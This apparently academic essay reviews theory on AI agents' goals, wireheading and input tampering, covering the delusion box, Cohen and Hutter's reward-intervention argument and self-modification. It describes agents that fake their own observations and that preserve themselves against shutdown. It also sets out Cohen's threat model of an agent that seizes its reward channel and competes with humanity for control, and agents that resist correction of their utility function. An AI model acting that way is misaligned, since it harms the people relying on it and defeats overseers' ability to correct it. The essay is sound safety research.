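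Continuity is sufficient for a best policy to exist, but not necessary. Armstrong's utility for leaving the lens alone forever is not continuous, since one use of tape after a billion steps would take it from 1 to 0, but it still has an obvious best policy. So goals of the form "never do this" may be less of a problem than goals that give the agent an incentive to put things off.

AIXI also has to score histories that stop. Some of its hypotheses predict only a finite number of percepts, which other authors have interpreted as a chance that the agent dies. Under the standard rule for summing rewards, the agent gets no reward after the history ends. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an action that half the time gives a reward of 2 and half the time ends the interaction, while a safe action always gives 1. If the rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always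 choosing the risky action is worth 2/3 and always choosing the safe one is worth 1.

For an environmental goal, giving zero reward after the history ends may be quite wrong, because an apricot stays on the plate when the robot's log ends. Wyeth and Hutter's framework lets the designer give finite histories their own scores, so "placed the apricot, then shut down" can score as highly as "placed the apricot and watched it". However, they doubt that the missing predictions should count as death, and suggest treating them as ignorance about what comes next. They study a rule under which the agent assumes the worst continuation, though they do not claim that ignorance always justifies such pessimism.

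None of this supplies a utility. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth calls the paper an early conference paper without complete proofs and says he does not think it is easy to write down a utility that is both safe and useful. The paper gives a designer a way to state a large class of history utilities for an ideal agent, with a guarantee that the agent has something definite to do.

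### When every agent has a goal

History utilities have the opposite defect as well. They can express so much that any behaviour at all maximises one of them.

Daniel Dewey proposed agents that judge possible futures with a built-in history utility, and proved that any agent whose next action is a fixed function of its history so far maximises some utility of this kind. The utility is 1 if every action in a history is the one that this agent would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 by doing what it does anyway. Dewey concluded that one cannot show that agents of this form have any characteristic behaviour, because every agent can be written in this form.

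An agent that always tapes up the photograph therefore maximises a history utility, as does one that places the apricot or one that spins on the spot. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh have a version for rewards, in which the agent receives +1 whenever it takes the action that a chosen policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. This reward singles out one policy, so it does not conflict with the tasks that no reward can express. In those tasks, several different policies are acceptable but combinations of them are not.

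One objection to calling such a function a goal is that it is redundant. An agent built around it would compute what the original agent does, label that action with a 1, and then choose the labelled action. Removing the last two steps would not change its behaviour. The objection doesn't refute Dewey's proof, because he claimed only that every agent can be written in this form. But it shows why the proof doesn't help a designer. To write down the function for an agent that reliably puts apricots on plates, the designer would first need that agent's complete policy, including what it does in rooms nobody has thought of, and could then run the policy directly without a utility.

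The same fact became central to a dispute about how advanced AI systems will behave. Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent, that is, they look like maximisers of expected utility. His claim rests on what philosophers call coherence arguments. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah explains that, according to these arguments, an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy. This means that some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation.

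Suppose an agent pays a cent to swap its apricot for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for an apricot. It ends up with the fruit it started with and three cents less. If its utility depends only on the fruit and money it ends up with, and more money is better, it could have done better by refusing all three swaps.

Shah's objection depends on what the utility function can take as input. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives the objection in three steps: any behaviour maximises some utility function, not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. The fruit trader, for example, could have a utility function over its whole history that assigns value to the sequence of swaps itself, and then three cents is just the price of something it likes. AI Impacts'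 *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any observed agent, which might have a utility function that ranks its exact history above every other.

According to the comment, Shah's logic is right, but he misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, reviewed the disagreement in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and broadly sided with Shah, though he thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. He later lost confidence in two definitions the post relies on, but still stood by its main argument. Grace (2021) disagreed with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She calls an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues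 that coherence arguments imply a pressure toward such behaviour. A pressure is weaker than a logical implication, so one could accept both her conclusion and the three steps.

For a designer, Shah's point seems hard to avoid as long as every history utility is allowed, because the claim "the agent maximises a history utility" then rules out no behaviour. Restricting the utilities gives the claim some content. If they may depend only on the final state of the world, the fruit trader no longer counts as maximising one, but the designer also can't use one to express the wish that nobody should die along the way.

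Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of learning agents, proposed restricting them by simplicity instead. The idea is that a goal explains an agent's behaviour only if the goal is much simpler than the behaviour. Her definition asks for a utility U and a set of beliefs about the environment, and considers every policy that would do at least as well by that utility and those beliefs as the agent's own. The agent has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if each of these policies satisfies

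complexity of the policy ≥ complexity of the beliefs + complexity of U + g

Suppose the goal has complexity 200, the beliefs 1,000, and the simplest policy that does as well as the agent 5,000. Then g can be as high as 3,800. With Dewey's utility, the goal contains a full copy of the policy, so its complexity is also about 5,000. It is still a utility function, but g cannot be positive once the beliefs are added, so by this measure it explains nothing.

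Counting only a description's length is a problem here, because "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is a short description of a policy that may be extremely hard to compute. Kosoy therefore at first counted the time and memory a computation takes as well. She later concluded that length alone would also work for ideal agents, because when beliefs cover all computable environments, the best policy is uncomputable and no program produces it.

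She also conjectured that highly intelligent agents, in this sense, have well-defined goals, so that two good explanations of the same agent could not differ much on what it should do. She came to think her formal statement of the conjecture was false, although another version might hold. A critic added that even if the conjecture were true, an observer might be unable to tell which of two utilities the agent has, because both could lead to the same policy.

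Kosoy's measure rules out Dewey's trivial utilities, but it would not rank goals about the world above goals about pictures. An agent might enter unfamiliar rooms, find the camera in each one and cover the lens with a photograph of an apricot. "Keep an apricot in the picture" is a short rule, and finding the lens in a strange room takes some skill. The agent could therefore score highly on the measure, with a simple utility over histories that explains everything it does without referring to the plate.

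## What would an ideal agent do if it could control its own inputs?

Taping a photograph over a camera lens gives an agent only crude control of its input, because the photograph shows one picture and the tape may slip. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered four kinds of ideal agent that can make their sensors report anything, and argued that three of them would feed themselves false observations. They offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, so their conclusions depend heavily on each argument's assumptions.

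### The delusion box

All four agents are variants of AIXI, with a prior ρ over the programs that might be their environment. A utility u scores every history, and a weight w(t, k) sets how much the utility at step k matters to an agent deciding at step t. Write ha for the history h followed by action a, hao for the same history once observation o has arrived, and |h| for the length of h. The agent picks the action with the highest value v(ha), where

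v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, |h|) u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The first line averages over the observations that might follow the action. The second adds the utility at this step to the value of the best next action. Each line refers to the other, so the agent looks ahead through every possible future and assumes that it will choose well at each later step.

Ring and Orseau then split the environment into an inner environment and the delusion box. The inner environment contains everything the designer cares about, such as the plate and the apricot. The box sits between the inner environment and the agent. Every action has two parts, a command for the inner environment and a program d for the box. When the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ) instead. At first d passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to d, so nobody in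 the room can react to how the agent alters its own observations.

An agent with a delusion box can command its gripper and reprogram its camera in the same step. This makes tampering easier than it was for the robot with the tape, which had to choose between the tape and the fruit.

The agent does not know about the box at the start, but Ring and Orseau assume it has since explored enough to believe in the box as strongly as each argument requires. Their arguments therefore concern what an agent does once it has this belief, and leave open whether it would ever form it.

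| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in the latest observation | the next m steps, equally | sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | each step half as much as the one before | shows itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally | shows itself something predictable |
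| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the step m steps ahead | does not use it consistently |

### Reward, goals and predictions

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace the reward in its observation with 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward per step it expects without using the box. If it tries the box, it can expect at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. If it doesn't, it can expect at most Pr + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would give it perfect reward. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

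P > Pr + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work switches by the time P exceeds 0.67, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time P exceeds 0.91. Both bounds rest on pessimistic assumptions about the box, so the agent may switch sooner. For example, if honest work earns r whether or not there is a box, and reaching for a missing box earns nothing, the threshold is r, which is 0.5 instead of 0.67 in the first case.

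After the switch, every command to the inner environment earns the same reward. Ring and Orseau have the agent break ties in dictionary order, so whether an apricot reaches the plate would depend on how the designer happened to label the actions. They compare the agent's behaviour with drug use but note that, unlike a drug user, the agent can leave the rest of its observation intact, so it still sees the room and can reason about it.

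The usual word for this, wireheading, comes from science fiction. Larry Niven wrote about "wireheads", people addicted to an electric current wired into the brain's pleasure centre. In the 1950s, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner had found that rats would press a lever again and again to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. In AI the word now covers several problems, and Everitt (2018) credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the initial idea of sorting them by type. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have no reward signal to take over, so they tamper with their inputs but do not wirehead in the sense used here.

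The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy the goal, and that utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose the shortest run of observations that would satisfy the goal takes s steps, the honest plan takes n, and the agent assigns probability P to the box being there. Faking the run is worth at least P × 2⁻ˢ and the honest plan at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the agent fakes the run if P > 2ˢ⁻ⁿ, and possibly at lower values of P. If s is 3 and n is 10, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, so the agent would abandon the honest plan even if it thought the chance of the box being there was only slightly above 1/128.

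That figure is low because the agent heavily discounts delayed rewards. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of half, the threshold would be 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. If the honest plan were as short as the fake, the threshold would be 1 and the agent would have no reason, on this argument, to fake anything. An honest plan that might fail is worth less, which lowers the threshold again.

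More importantly for a designer, Ring and Orseau also assume that the goal depends only on observations, although their framework allows a utility to depend on actions as well. A history utility that included actions could give 0 to faked observations, as it does to the taped photograph, if the designer knew which part of an action programs the box. So their argument applies to goals about what the agent sees, and does not show that every built-in history utility would lead the agent to use the box.

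The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the probability it had given to the remaining hypotheses, so it might make about 1,000 errors before it reliably predicts a world with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The hypothesis that a delusion box exists, whatever world lies behind it, is much less specific. If its prior is 2⁻²⁰, the agent can become confident in it after about 20 errors. It can then program the box to show a black picture forever and make no more errors.

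### Why the knowledge-seeker keeps looking

The knowledge-seeking agent wants ρ(h) to be as small as possible at some fixed distance in the future. ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the environments that fit the history, so the agent prefers histories that rule out as many environments as possible. (The utility −ρ(h) is negative, outside the range from 0 to 1 that Ring and Orseau set for utilities, but adding 1 would fix this without changing any choice.)

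The box can't help with this because the agent wrote the program and already knows what it will show. If the agent programs a black picture, every environment that contains a delusion box produces a black picture, so the agent can't rule any of them out. ρ(h) then never falls below the combined prior of all environments with a box. To lower it further, the agent has to look at the real room to find out which of these environments it is in.

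Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*. It could still use it now and then, and some uses, such as turning every picture into its negative, would lose no information. Their argument also covers only an optimal version of the agent, which predicts the results of its actions using the true environment but still scores histories by what a learner could rule out. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

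They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to implement artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. This is a weak recommendation for anybody with a goal other than knowledge. The agent would put an apricot on the plate, or smash the plate, if it could learn something by doing so. It might find a television full of static more rewarding than either, because each new frame rules out nearly all the environments that were still possible. The agent is immune to the box because it seeks new information, which no fixed picture can keep providing. A goal like "an apricot is on the plate" would not give it that immunity.

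### When the agent can die

So far, using the box has carried no risk for the agents. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. The code is now stored in the inner environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. Each action gains a third part, the code the agent proposes for its next step, and each observation includes the code the environment actually returns.

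For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the original and 0 otherwise. It can become extremely cautious. Once it thinks an action is likely enough to delete its code for one step, it never takes that action again, so it never finds out if it was wrong or if the danger has passed.

They then argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. In the special case they consider, the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton" that always sends the same command and always programs the box to show 0. The agent sets its reward to 1 at every step while its own code is intact, and its reward is 0 if the code is replaced. This matches the survival agent's utility, and both agents give equal weight to each of the next m steps, so the same policy is best for both.

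The result depends mostly on the choice of simpleton, because the agent would lose nothing by being replaced if the replacement program also set the reward to 1. Ring and Orseau claim that real-world reward-seekers with access to a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", which goes well beyond their special case. It seems safe to make the narrower claim that once an agent supplies its own reward, the plate has no further value to it, but a person who might switch the agent off matters because the reward would stop.

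The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice because it has to replace its real observations to fake the goal, and it can't see threats while it does so. Ring and Orseau suggest it might first look for safety, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. If pursuing the goal in the inner environment is safer, it might do that instead. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem because it needs information to stay alive, but new information leads to prediction errors.

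The knowledge-seeking agent also has to preserve its code to keep learning. Ring and Orseau argue that it still differs from a survival agent. They illustrate this with a related agent that gets 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent can't be surprised unless it stays intact, but survival alone doesn't guarantee a surprise.

### Would an agent go looking for the box?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover by experiment that it can control its reward, a step that Ring and Orseau had assumed. To explain the idea, Cohen and Hutter imagine, in an article that The Decoder republished, a magic box (unrelated to the delusion box) that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and the agent receives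 the number in the picture as its reward.

Even though the magic box measures the right thing, two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it rejects the distal hypothesis and sets out to maximise the number the camera sees.

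For the apricot agent, the distal hypothesis would be that reward comes from apricots on the plate, and the proximal hypothesis would be that reward comes from pictures of apricots.

Cohen went through the argument's six assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.* Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out within a few rounds what each game rewards.
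2. *It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.* Cohen does not think this must hold, since he has designed an agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to lead there.
3. *It does not start out finding the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.*
4. *It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.* Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually devise a cheap experiment.
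5. *Its actions are rich enough that some course of action would let it take over the world,* and it can find one.
6. *It can probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that can be won.* The opponents here are people who want the agent's resources for something else, such as growing food.

Cohen gives chess as a case where the third assumption fails. The hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates simulated games, so a chess agent would not spend time on the second. The assumption becomes more plausible for an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers, because the proximal hypothesis then adds little to what it already has to model.

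How implausible can the proximal hypothesis be before a test stops being worthwhile? Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work and has N steps left. It gives the proximal hypothesis probability p. If that hypothesis is false, a test wastes one step and costs 0.6. If it is true, the agent earns 1 instead of 0.6 from then on, including during the test. The expected gain from testing is

p × 0.4N − (1 − p) × 0.6.

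With five steps left, the agent tests only if p is above about 0.23, but with a thousand steps left, 0.0015 is enough. Cohen says an agent shouldn't bother to test if it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares about only its next five rewards. With the numbers above, an agent with those odds would test if it had more than about 1.5 billion steps left. So the further ahead the agent plans, the more strongly a designer must bias it towards the distal hypothesis. Ring and Orseau's threshold for the reward-seeker is so high because their bound treats an attempt as worthless if there is no box. An agent that can try for one step and go back to work needs much less confidence.

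The result changes if a test could get the agent switched off. If the probability of this is 0.01 and it ends all reward, the expected loss also grows with N, so p has to be above about 0.015 for the test to be worthwhile, however far ahead the agent plans. The fourth assumption therefore requires an experiment that people either won't notice or won't mind.

An interviewer suggested staging the paper test during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a way to signal this, perhaps a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody presses the button, which would fit the data as well as the original hypothesis did. He acknowledged that enough such steps might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and said he would like people to study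 this.

### From tampering to takeover

An agent that has settled on the proximal hypothesis could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera and stop there. Cohen and Hutter think it would keep acting, because people, asteroids or cosmic rays might still interfere with the camera. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says an agent that could raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 would take whatever actions achieved this. Spending more energy on protection can always reduce the risk a little further, so the agent would compete with humanity for all available energy. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had already warned that an agent able to neutralise every intelligent threat could intervene in its own reward.

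The interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't take the easier route of changing the number in its own memory. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut the agent down, so it would still need to control them. Cohen's agent behaves much like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker does once its code is at risk, except that it also has to secure a camera.

Only this last part of the argument needs the fifth and sixth assumptions. An agent that satisfies the first four already prefers a high number in front of the camera to a good world. If it has no way to gain power, Cohen thinks it would behave well for as long as people could stop it, since they would turn it off if it did anything that looked bad.

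One of the interviewers doubted that a single agent would get so far, since other AI systems of similar ability could restrain it and past attempts to take over the world have failed. Cohen agreed that taking over is hard, but argued that systems built the same way would also want control of their own reward, so an advanced agent could offer to secure it for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This reply requires the other systems to satisfy the first four assumptions too.

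### Which assumptions do critics reject?

Turner had already warned against giving AIXI rewards based on a camera's colour values, and he accepts the conclusion for AIXI. But in *Reward is not the optimization target*, he denies that it matters in practice, because he does not expect deep reinforcement learning to produce agents that mainly want reward. If someone trains an agent by pressing a button when it puts away trash, the agent may end up caring about putting away trash, and pressing the button itself would not help it do that.

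In the same Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replies that "the agent wants to win at chess" and "the agent is certain that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent, one for which the third assumption fails. This makes the disagreement narrower than it first appears. On this reading, Turner expects training to produce a strong attachment to trash or chess, while Cohen expects such attachments mostly in narrow systems. Cohen argues that an agent that has to pick up new tasks as it goes must treat some observation, such as a game's score or a user's "perfect, that's great", as evidence about what to do, and that it could tamper with that observation instead of doing the task.

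A different objection is that an agent could hold up the paper, receive a reward of 1, and conclude only that paper fools the camera. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. Manufactured reward would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and an agent could disregard it once it knew the source. The difficulty is to build an agent that treats its rewards as evidence of something else, and to make that something an apricot on a plate. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, the number that arrives is the reward itself, not evidence of something else, so the test settles whether holding up the paper earns reward.

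Cohen also dislikes the common term "specification gaming" for this kind of failure, because it suggests that a designer could avoid it by specifying the reward more carefully. In the thought experiment, the magic box is right by assumption. The failure occurs because the box's number reaches the agent through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with.

### AIXI inside its own world

AIXI can treat a delusion box as part of its environment, since it can consider hypotheses in which its camera gives false images. But it can't represent a threat to its own code. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a dualist that assumes nothing in the environment can alter its policy, like a person playing a video game who presses buttons and watches the screen. This is why Ring and Orseau had to move the agent's code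 into the environment before survival could matter, and even then a computer outside the environment ran it.

The argument about tampering might be an artefact of AIXI's odd position outside the world. Researchers have long said that AIXI fails as an embedded agent (one that is part of its environment), but Wyeth reports that he could not find a solid formal proof. He and Hutter therefore analysed the most direct repair, joint AIXI, which predicts both its actions and its percepts with a single universal distribution, as if the same laws produced both.

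Wyeth and Hutter prove their negative result in an environment where the agent outputs a bit, 0 or 1, and observes only that same bit, returned as its reward. They chose this environment for its simplicity and do not discuss input tampering, but it also works as a minimal delusion box because the agent sets its own reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns that its reward equals its action. Ordinary AIXI's beliefs do not have this problem.

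An embedded agent that couldn't learn that it controls its reward would be safe from wireheading but somewhat less intelligent. The proof doesn't show that joint AIXI is such an agent, because it requires an adversary to choose the actions, in a sequence that no computer program could generate. Left to itself, joint AIXI might never act that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong with this approach, not as a serious proposal for an embedded agent.

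A small correction also removes the failure. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some hypotheses stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent's predictions converge on the truth in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. The environment that returns the agent's own bit is one of these, so with the correction, an agent that models itself as part of the world also learns that it can set its own reward. Whether the result extends to environments that involve chance is still an open problem.

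## Does a built-in scoring function avoid the problems of a reward signal?

An agent that maximises a reward signal has a reason to take control of whatever produces the signal. A designer could try to remove that reason by putting the scoring function inside the agent and having the agent plan with it. Daniel Dewey proposed this in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards, and that this goal does not match human goals. His observation-utility agent scores each possible future with its current utility function over interaction histories. Such an agent has no general reason to alter that function, though it may still have a reason to feed it misleading observations.

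### Predicting a score and computing one

Both kinds of agent look ahead at possible histories. Let P(h | a) be the probability of a complete history h if the agent takes action a and then keeps following whatever rule it has for choosing actions.

Reward maximiser: value of a = Σₕ P(h | a) × (total reward recorded in h)

Observation-utility agent: value of a = Σₕ P(h | a) × U(h)

Mathematically, a reward signal is the special case in which U is computed only from the rewards in the history. In practice, a reward maximiser predicts the number it will receive, so anything that changes that number matters to it, whereas an observation-utility agent predicts its actions and observations, then computes the score itself while it is still planning.

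Adding an earlier step to the apricot example shows the difference. Suppose the scoring function is a program on a chip. It gives 1 to any history in which the agent places an apricot and sees it on the plate, and 0 to all others. At the first step, the agent can overwrite this program with one that returns 1 for everything. At the second step, it places the apricot, tapes up the photograph or does nothing.

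If the chip's output reaches the agent as a reward signal, the agent expects a reward of 1 after overwriting the program and at most 0.9 otherwise, so it overwrites the program. An observation-utility agent with the same chip reasons differently:

1. If it leaves the program alone, its later self will place the apricot. The present program gives the resulting histories an average score of 0.9.
2. If it overwrites the program, its later self will rate all three actions equally. Suppose it then picks one at random, so it places the apricot a third of the time.
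3. The present program gives these histories an average score of 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3.
4. Since 0.9 is more than 0.3, the agent leaves the program alone.

The agent evaluates overwriting with its present program, so the 1s that the new program would return do not count. Overwriting matters only because it changes what the agent does later, and the present program scores that change as worse. The exception is a utility function that directly values histories in which the agent alters itself.

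### The hardware objection

Curt Welch objected in Tyler's newsgroup thread *Learning What to Value* (2011), which discussed Dewey's paper when it appeared. He argued that any real observation-utility agent must contain hardware that calculates the expected value, so it can be seen as two machines, a calculator and a chooser that picks actions to maximise the calculator's output. A sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it can modify the calculator, and Welch thought it made no difference whether we call that hardware part of the agent or part of the environment.

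Dewey replied that being able to alter the calculator does not give the agent a motive to do so. An observation-utility agent tries to bring about a world that scores highly according to U, rather than one to which it will later assign a high utility. Altering the hardware usually doesn't make the world score higher according to U.

Dewey seems right about the agent he defined, but a designer could easily build Welch's machine by mistake. If the chooser has learned to predict the calculator's output and act to raise it, the whole machine is a reward maximiser whose reward comes from its own calculator. An engineer could not distinguish the two designs by their parts lists, because both contain a calculator and a chooser.

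Tyler took a middle position. He thought Dewey's agents were quite likely to wirehead unless their designers took special care. But he also thought that a designer who puts the scorer inside the agent can build in the goal directly, whereas an agent with an external scorer has to work out the goal from the signal.

### Three ways to judge a rewritten self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved theorems about when an agent will rewrite itself. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function or policy that it will use from the next step on. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which deliberately overestimates what a real agent could do. They compare three kinds of agent:

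- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function, and assumes that it will keep following its current policy whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts what its rewritten self would actually do.

In the two-step apricot example, they value the overwriting of the chip as follows:

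| Agent | Overwrite the program | Leave it alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 | 0.9 | overwrites it |
| Ignorant | 0.9 | 0.9 | could do either |
| Realistic | 0.3 | 0.9 | leaves it alone |

The theorems show that these results are general. A hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible value by giving itself a utility function that returns 1 for everything. An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, so it may wreck its own program by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

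Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent modifies itself only if it strictly gains from the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues let the agent break ties arbitrarily. They also point out that Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents, the kind that ties can ruin.

In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The agent can set its own utility to 1 forever by typing a certain command instead of a move. A hedonistic agent types the command, but a realistic agent does not, because its future self would no longer care about winning and would play worse chess.

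The utility function does not have to penalise self-modification for this to work. This is convenient because some modifications are useful, such as one that makes the program run faster, and a designer would find it hard to allow only those. However, the theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and the paper leaves open how an agent would learn this.

A realistic agent also protects its utility function when that function is wrong. If the designer wrote "apricot" but meant "peach", the agent would resist the correction, because a future in which it puts out peaches scores badly under its current utility function.

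### Which arrows lead to the reward?

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed the same problem with causal influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it maximises, and circles everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may directly influence Y.

The diagrams help to find instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. This requires a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward. If no such chain exists, the agent has no incentive to cause the event. A chain shows only that there may be an incentive, because an arrow stands for a possible influence, which could be zero.

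For an ordinary reward maximiser, two chains lead from the first action to the next reward:

action 1 → world state 2 → reward 2

action 1 → reward function 2 → reward 2

The designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing the world state, but the agent could also earn reward by tampering with the function that computes it.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues remove this chain with *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Let Θₜ be the reward function in use at step t, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) the reward it gives to state Sₜ. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps. The modified agent maximises the expected value of Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead, so it judges every later state with its current function. Its actions can't influence Θₖ, which is already set when it acts.

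A longer chain remains:

action 1 → reward function 2 → action 2 → world state 3 → reward 3

The new reward function no longer determines how the agent scores the future, but it still determines what the agent will do next. The agent therefore has a reason to preserve its current function, just like the realistic agent. A designer can remove this effect from the agent's planning too, by making the agent plan as if it will choose all its later actions with its current function. The ignorant agent plans this way. In the earlier paper this was a defect because the agent might damage itself, but here it has the advantage that the agent has no reason to resist correction.

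Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world. The agent should push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out, but its initial reward function rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Walking onto the user's square corrects the function. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

An optimal reward maximiser sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1, then collects both. An optimal agent that considers how a new scoring function would change its behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores that change neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. So a designer has to decide whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than being able to correct it.

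Both versions assume that certain arrows are missing. For instance, they assume that nothing in the world responds directly to the agent's reward function. If other agents could read the function and cooperated only with agents whose goals they liked, the agent might gain by rewriting it.

### The agent can still cover the lens

A built-in function does not protect the observations it scores. If it scores only the picture, the agent has no incentive to alter the function but still covers the lens, just as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box.

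Everitt, Filan and colleagues state this limit for their chess player. Their theorem shows that the player will not change its utility function, but it might still change the chessboard program so that it receives false reports of winning.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this problem with a second grid world, in which the agent sees only four squares at a time. By visiting certain places, it can add fake diamonds to its view, and these stay in its view wherever it goes. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can fool that camera without obstructing its own view. One remedy they propose is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the hidden state.

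The essay *Stable Pointers to Value II*, by Abram Demski, describes an agent with a neural network that recognises successful bridge-building. The agent could make the network register success by playing a video of bridge-building to its camera. The designers could train the network on examples of a television in front of the camera, labelled as failures. But they can't think of every trick in advance, especially if the agent keeps learning while the network stays the same.

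### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Demski calls a reward maximiser's incentive to hack the source of its rewards the "easy problem of wireheading", which observation-utility agents solve. The "hard problem" arises when nobody can write down the utility function, so the score has to depend on something like how much a person likes the agent's plan. The agent can usually manipulate that person. Building the scoring function into the agent doesn't remove this problem, because the function still depends on information from that person.

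The video of the bridge does not fit neatly into either category, and Demski treats it as part of an analogous problem about environmental goals. The apricot designer could run into all of these problems, since the agent might overwrite the chip, persuade the designer that photographs count as fruit, or cover the lens.

Demski also considers approval-directed agents, which choose the single action a person would approve of most, without planning to increase approval over time. This removes the incentive to manipulate the person over many steps. But these agents need a trustworthy model of the person's approval, and they might be much less capable than agents that plan ahead.

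### Agents that learn their utility function

Dewey's own proposal for an unknown utility function was the *value learner*. It assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions and treats its history as evidence about which one is right:

value of a = Σₕ P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

The designer has to supply P(U | h), a rule for what counts as evidence about the utility function.

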